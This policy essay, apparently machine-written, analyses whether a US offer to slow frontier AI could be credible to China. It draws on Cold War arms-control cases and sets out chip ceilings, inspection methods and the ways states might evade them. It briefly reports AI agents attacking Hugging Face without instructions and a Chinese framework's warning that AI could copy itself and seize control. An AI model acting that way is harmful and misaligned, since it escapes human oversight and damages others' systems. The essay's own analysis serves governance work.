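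The paper also published a long report, which People's Daily ran in English as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Stan identifies three researchers the paper interviewed. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while asking for limits on its chips, computing power and models and openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as a matter of national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

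Xiang's point is the most damaging because it would hold whatever Amodei's motives were. Xiao's point is about motives and resembles Karpf's. Since an American critic and a Chinese state newspaper make much the same complaint, bias against a foreign source can't fully explain it.

China's commerce ministry spoke of "technological hegemony". Stan presents this as the ministry's answer to the essay and mocks it for treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But the ministry may have been answering Washington. KPBS reports that it accused the United States of pursuing an AI "monopoly" when it rejected an advisory on distillation that the FBI and two other agencies had issued a few days before the essay. Trump had no intention of adopting Amodei's slowdown, but the export controls were already American policy, and Liu's remark suggests why Chinese readers might not separate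 the company from the state.

In an article published on 13 September, China's state security minister accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Amodei's article had come out the day before, so the minister had probably already written his. If so, it is better evidence of what Chinese security officials already believed than of how they received the proposal.

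Amodei's tone probably did some harm too. In a letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it authoritarian and a grave danger. He suggested starting from what both countries stand to lose. But Khrushchev praised Kennedy's 1963 speech even though it attacked communism, so harsh words don't necessarily ruin an offer if its terms are good. Unlike Amodei, Kennedy didn't also ask for his rival's supplies to be cut off.

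### The dangers both governments name

Shultz complains that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. In a television interview after the essay, Amodei granted only that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons, saying, "Even the Chinese don't want that."

Shultz has a good case. In September 2024 a Chinese standards body warned in an AI safety framework that AI systems might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans, and that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. On 14 September 2026, the day Guo spoke of fearmongering, China issued a safety framework that includes some of the same risks as Amodei's essay. Listing risks doesn't prove that Chinese companies take precautions against them, and American companies also had lists of risks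 when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The two governments had first discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 their negotiators took up the subject again during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Trump received Xi in Washington a few days later. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

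The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to reveal.

Guo was much warmer about the dialogue. On 28 September, two weeks after his remark about fearmongering, he called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had suggested that it could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These are among the dangers Amodei wrote about.

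Within two weeks, Guo had therefore objected to one American initiative on AI risk and welcomed another. Part of the difference must be that the dialogue came from a president and Amodei's essay from a businessman. But the terms also differed, since the dialogue would not slow China down or lock in an American lead, and it came without new export controls. Moscow made a similar distinction when it refused the 1964 missile freeze after gladly joining an atomic agency that did not restrict its weapons.

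Even a warning channel would require each government to disclose some information to the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to tell each other about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

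A government that reports such an accident reveals something about what its companies' systems can do and how badly they are guarded. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. But the victim of an attack will often already know about it, so a warning may reveal less than officials fear.

By November there was little visible progress. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state agency's report of 11 November, quotes Bessent as saying that the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". He said the two countries were setting up the warning channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The first round was due that month, but he still described the useful parts of the dialogue as yet to come. It is unclear whether the round took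 place on time.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that the U.S.-China relationship would allow. He still saw value in talks that helped each government understand the risks.

### How Washington received China's offers

China has also made proposals, and Washington has mostly been unreceptive. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters and said it wanted to share AI more widely with developing countries.

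That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a United Nations meeting that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. This made American support for the Chinese proposal look unlikely, though he was not referring to it in particular. The United States also had a practical reason to refuse, since an organisation based in Shanghai, with members largely from developing countries, would be unlikely to follow American wishes.

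The positions of 1946 have more or less reversed. The Soviet Union distrusted an international atomic authority then because most members of the United Nations voted with the United States. China now wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, and the United States objects. Each government seems to favor international rules most when it expects a majority of countries to vote with it.

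Xi has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. This offer is more tangible than a promise to share benefits later, since a programmer in Kenya can have the model today. Like Eisenhower's offer of reactors, it can be useful to the people who receive it and still serve the giver's interests. A company that is behind loses less by giving its model away, and every free Chinese model makes it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to charge for theirs.

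American officials have focused on how Chinese models got their abilities. In the advisory that angered the commerce ministry, the three agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by distillation. The ministry called this groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. The advisory wasn't a response to Xi's offer, but if the agencies are right, Washington is unlikely to be grateful for what China is giving away, because some of it came from American companies.

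In July 2024 the Biden administration co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping poorer countries develop AI, a few months after China had supported an American resolution on safe AI. Neither resolution required much of any country, and the same was true of the arms reduction resolution that Stalin accepted in 1946. Governments in both periods were able to support a rival's draft, which suggests that they objected to particular terms more than to who had proposed them.

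### How far the comparison with 1955 goes

Eisenhower commanded the aircraft he offered to let the Soviets observe, whereas Amodei can't sign a treaty or promise to relax an export control. Unlike a president, though, company heads can slow their own work without asking Congress. If all the leading American companies did so, China would see a real change before anyone asked it for anything. But a company that slows alone loses customers to the others, so Amodei wants them to act together.

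The American lead in AI also seems much smaller than the American nuclear lead in 1955. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes a freeze less attractive to Beijing, as it did to Moscow in 1964.

The lead is also harder to define. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities he means, how large the lead is and how long it would last. A country could have the second-best model and still be ahead in factories, energy or engineers. A seven-month lag on a set of tests may matter very little on a battlefield, or a great deal if the leading systems soon start to improve themselves. The two governments could look at the same gap and sincerely disagree about who would gain from keeping it the same size.

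In 1955 the weaker power had more to hide. Today American companies guard their best models while Chinese companies publish many of theirs, and Amodei wants American security to be tighter still. If the two countries inspected each other's laboratories, they might expose more American secrets than Chinese ones. China would also have secrets to protect, such as how many restricted chips it has obtained and where they are.

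AI may differ most from the Cold War cases in that the danger does not depend on either country's intentions. A bomber in Nebraska would fly to Moscow only if someone sent it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no instructions to do so, and the next target could be in China. Beijing would therefore gain something from greater care in American laboratories even without signing an agreement or trusting anyone. The Soviet Union would have gained much less from Open Skies. Still, a shared danger doesn't end a rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept building hydrogen bombs despite fears like those of Kurchatov and his colleagues.

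Amodei turned mainly to American law in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He mentioned international coordination sparingly, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He also repeated that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Lifland, who works on AI forecasts and policy at the AI Futures Project, thinks this gets the order wrong. He believes making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead, so China's agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work, going as slowly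 as they could without losing.

China might use the pause to catch up, but the United States would not need years to find out. With a seven-month lead, it could stop completely for about half a year and still be slightly ahead if the talks failed.

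## What would make an AI leader's offer believable

The Cold War cases suggest six tests for an offer from the leader in AI. None predicts every outcome, so for each test the table gives a case that supports it and a case that contradicts it.

| Test | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pays first | Gorbachev's troop cuts slowly won Western trust | Moscow joined the atomic agency without any American sacrifice |
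| The price grows with the lead | Moscow refused the 1964 missile freeze, which would have preserved the American lead | Moscow never bargained over the ratio of contributions to the atomic pool |
| Inspection shows compliance and little else | Moscow accepted a sensor at a missile factory gate after refusing inspections anywhere | Moscow refused the Open Skies test strip, which would have revealed almost nothing |
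| The offer comes without measures that weaken the recipient | Chinese critics objected that Amodei's slowdown came with chip controls | Moscow signed the 1987 missile treaty while the West still restricted technology sales |
| The maker can bind its government | Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's promise, which later presidents would have had to keep | Bush and Gorbachev withdrew tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 without a treaty |
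| The offer survives a yes | Washington shelved its own troop ceiling after Moscow accepted it | Moscow kept negotiating with Washington afterwards |

The tests of price and inspection matter most, because they decide whether the rival would be better off if everyone kept their word.

### A limit on chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for limiting AI start with a count of those chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has 5 million advanced chips and China has 1 million.

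| Plan | American chips | Chinese chips | Ratio at first | Ratio once China reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 5 million | 1 million | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Cut of 40 percent each | 3 million | 600,000 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 4 million | 4 million | 1 million | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 2 million | 2 million | 1 million | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The United States would not have to give up any chips under a freeze. A common ceiling of 2 million would require it to give up 3 million, while China would give up none and could add another million. The larger the US lead, the more chips it would have to give up. If it had 8 million, it would have to give up 6 million to meet the same ceiling.

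The real gap is probably wider. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 1.12 million belong to China. If American companies own most of the rest, as seems likely, a real ceiling of 2 million would be a far greater sacrifice for them than in the example.

China would also give something up under the ceiling. If it expected to have 4 million chips in five years, it would be giving up 2 million of them. It would also need a way to get the extra million the ceiling allows. If American export controls kept it from buying them and its own factories were slow, the United States could stay well ahead for years under a treaty that looked equal.

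No president is likely to switch off 3 million chips in a day, but the United States could switch off 500,000 every three months for a year and a half while China let inspectors count its chips. If China quit after the first three months, the United States would still have 4.5 million chips running and could switch the other 500,000 back on.

### Inspecting data centres

Chip counts are the easiest part of an agreement to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. These inspections would reveal the chips' locations, which would interest military planners, and might expose smuggled chips in China. Chips could instead report their own rough location by answering signals from servers around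 the world, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers.

Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because the cooling equipment looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs about the same cooling as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a government is hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

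They are more hopeful about tracking new chips, because three companies make nearly all advanced memory and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. But China is building its own supply chain. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's market for AI servers this year. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories too, a much bigger request than seeing TSMC's sales records.

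A count also doesn't show what the chips are doing. A company could keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could compare them with the total work its chips were able to do. In an invented example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm records for 97 percent of that, about 6.5 million chip-hours remain unexplained. That is too little to hide a forbidden training run that needs 50 million. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing, and once a forbidden run needs only 5 million, the same records can no longer rule one out.

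To check the records, inspectors would repeat part of the training and see whether they got the same result. They would need the company's code and data, so they would have to work in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

Other methods would reveal less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six separate ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. They think each could eventually give real evidence on its own, but they expect cheats to get around the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further.

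| Method | What else it might reveal | How close it is to working |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Locations, and any smuggled chips | Could start now |
| Satellite photographs | Little that a rival can't already see | Works for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Slowing the connections between groups of chips | The layout of the data centre | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
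| Repeating part of a recorded training run | Code, data and models, if the site leaks | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Power meters and devices on the network | Some of what the chips are working on | Needs years of research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff know | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well it would work |

Slowing the connections between chips deserves more attention than it gets. Chips have to exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model together, but much less to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, much as the sensor at the Soviet factory gate checked missiles without revealing their design.

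Third-party monitors could also work inside the companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a federal inspector is present. But that inspector works for the slaughterhouse's own government, while American and Chinese monitors would each have to convince a foreign rival. China has no rule giving outside evaluators a continuing place in its laboratories. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, while the new safety framework that asks developers to check safety during training is only guidance.

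Even perfect records would not show whether a model is dangerous, which is the most important fact about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this with nuclear treaties, where experts can measure a missile against an objective standard. Nobody has an equally accepted way to measure the harm an AI system might do. An agreement would probably have to limit chips or computing instead, and its signatories would have to hope that these track the danger well enough.

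The United States could make the first concession by opening one of its own data centres to Chinese or neutral inspectors for a count and a trial of the equipment. It should choose a site with no secret models. The Soviet refusal of the 1956 test strip suggests that Beijing might see even this as the start of something larger, so Washington would have to say that a trial committed neither side to a second one.

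### Sharing the benefits

A promise to share the benefits of future AI is the hardest offer for rivals to believe, though it is the easiest to make. It also does nothing about a rival's fear of military inferiority, so it would work better alongside a chip ceiling than in place of one.

An AI leader's offer would be more believable if the leader first delivered something it couldn't take back. Access to a model on an American server is useful, but the owner can cut it off the next day. If a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reports that Beijing has proposed export controls that could restrict China's own free models. Foreign companies that rely on those models are worried about future versions, because the copies they already have would still work.

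The leader could also let hospitals and universities in other countries, including China, use chips equal to a tenth of its lead. In the example, the lead is 4 million chips, so they would have the use of 400,000, rising to 700,000 if the lead grew to 7 million. A neutral country could hold the chips, with the right to keep them running if the United States withdrew. Washington would then lose the chips if it broke its word. Quek found that this kind of signal could be credible even when the sender gave up little to send it.

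American policy is moving away from sharing. After returning from Asia in November 2026, Trump said he would penalise companies that tried to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If Washington does this even to companies building in friendly countries, it will have trouble convincing China that it intends to share.

Recipients would also want to know that a shared model was the one its owner claimed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the methods for checking training could show this, and even that the owner isn't keeping a better model. The second check would be much more intrusive, because the owner would have to reveal how good its other models were.

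### Export controls as a concession

The United States could offer to relax its export controls, which is more tangible than a promise about the future. A good plan would combine this with the chip ceiling. American companies would sell China the million chips it needed to reach 2 million, in four batches of 250,000. Each batch would go to data centres with inspectors. If China cheated after the first batch, it would have gained 250,000 chips, or 5 percent of the American total. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use chips could replace blanket bans and bring American companies more revenue.

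*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes a less generous policy. It would peg the quality of exported chips to the best that China can make itself and so keep a fixed American advantage. China would get more chips but stay behind by design, as the Soviet Union would have under Johnson's freeze.

It is unclear how much Beijing would concede for relief from US chip controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that China has grown more confident in its own chips and more comfortable with the existing controls. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, a December 2025 article in The National Interest, complained that Trump had given China access to chips it didn't want. But AI Frontiers cites reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. The companies and the government may want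 different things.

China seems to want to prevent new export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Two days later, Xi received Trump very warmly in Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A promise of no further controls might therefore be worth more to Beijing than the repeal of old ones, and it would be easier for Washington to give.

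Beijing would have to believe that promise too, and recent American policy has been erratic. Early in his second term Trump banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. In December 2025 he decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. By the end of November 2026 shipments of that generation of chips had halted, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. His commerce secretary favours selling chips to China, while his treasury secretary is more hawkish. Trump said he wanted to sell only older chips and would be fine with selling none.

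An offer from this administration would not survive China's acceptance unless the cabinet agreed beforehand on what it would do next. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon than a president's promise. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that the two countries would get along while both men were in charge, according to The Straits Times, but Trump has only two years left in office.

### What Beijing might accept

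Chinese officials have said more about what they dislike than about terms they would sign. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither statement mentions a limit on chips or training.

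The *Global Times* editorial against Amodei, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, accused him of wanting to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and argued that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The experts Qi (2026) interviewed for the same newspaper in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* wanted more coordination between major economies and "open, inclusive governance". These complaints suggest that Beijing would rather help write the rules, as Moscow did with the atomic agency, than accept rules that others have written, though a state newspaper has reasons to say this whatever the government wants.

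Zhao, the analyst, thought the most practical places to start were warnings about incidents, uncontrollable agents, and misuse by groups outside governments. He also pointed out that the Foreign Ministry had objected to Amodei's talk of a Chinese threat but had taken no position on any specific way to slow AI down. If he is right, Beijing hasn't yet refused a chip ceiling.

Mentioning the Cold War may make an offer less believable. An American columnist who met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in Beijing brought up the slow growth of nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," one of them replied, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). Arms agreements were hardly the main cause of the Soviet collapse, but someone who thinks they were will look for a trap in any offer modelled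 on them.

Private talks would be a better place to find out. Chan argued at a Brookings event in October that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that the leadership approves. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also reports that he advised starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because nobody had the data for it.

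A leader can drop a private promise without embarrassment. Washington could therefore sound out Beijing in private about the terms, then announce its own first step in public, which would make it harder to take back. In November, by contrast, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" without saying what they were.

A third country might also present the plan. Any Chinese officials who would distrust an American proposal might be more willing to accept the same ceiling from Singapore or Brazil. Third countries could supply inspectors too, and those that make chips or memory could provide sales records. But the main suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so Beijing would have some reason to doubt their neutrality.

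### The case against going first

China could accept a first step and give nothing in return, so the step should be large enough to be believed but small enough for the United States to absorb the loss. Suppose an American chip earns 2 dollars an hour, another invented figure. Switching off 500,000 chips for six months would cost about 4.3 billion dollars in lost earnings, which is a lot to spend on publicity. The United States would still have four and a half times as many chips as China, and it could switch the 500,000 back on if China did not respond. But it could not recover the lost earnings, and American companies would want to know who was going to cover them.

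A harder objection is that the American lead may be the only safeguard against somebody reckless building dangerous AI first. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and security preserved the lead. When asked about a pause, Vice President JD Vance wondered whether China would pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his answer as a reason to develop better verification.

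A lead does protect against cheating. If both countries freeze and China hides a million chips, it has 2 million against the other country's 5 million. If both accept a ceiling of 2 million and China hides a million, it has 3 million against the honest country's 2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide are hard to trace to any owner, so the worry has some basis, although no one country is likely to have all of them.

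But this argument justifies a much smaller lead than five to one. If inspectors could be sure that China was hiding no more than 100,000 chips, the United States would need only 2.1 million to China's 2 million to be safe from that kind of cheating. If they could rule out only a million hidden chips, it would need 3 million. Better inspection lets the leader offer better terms. Washington could propose ceilings of 3 million chips for itself and 2 million for China, then lower its own to 2 million as inspectors became more confident. Beijing might dislike the unequal start, but the extra chips would be justified by the limits of inspection, and the inequality would be temporary.

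Others think China will take an offer seriously only if refusing it is painful. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The history of the atomic agency gives them some support, since Moscow became much more interested in the agency once Washington was going ahead without the Soviets.

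Pressure can work if it stops when the rival accepts the offer. China would have a reason to accept a ceiling if doing so ended the controls, but Amodei asked for controls that continue whatever China does, which only keep it weaker. China can also apply pressure by reinstating its suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Finally, Beijing may call American offers propaganda because it wants to race whatever the terms are and finds it convenient to blame Washington. Trump also dismissed the slowdown, calling the fears behind it a "hoax", so a leader can give a hostile answer without carefully analyzing the terms.

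Washington could learn something about whether China would accept fair limits by making a better offer. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is willing. A willing China would accept a good offer 80 percent of the time, and an unwilling one would accept it 10 percent of the time, perhaps to gain time. If China refuses, the chance that it is willing falls to about 18 percent. Now suppose Washington instead offers a freeze with export controls attached, which a willing China would accept only 15 percent of the time and an unwilling one still 10 percent. After a refusal, the chance that China is willing is still about 49 percent, so Washington has learned almost nothing.
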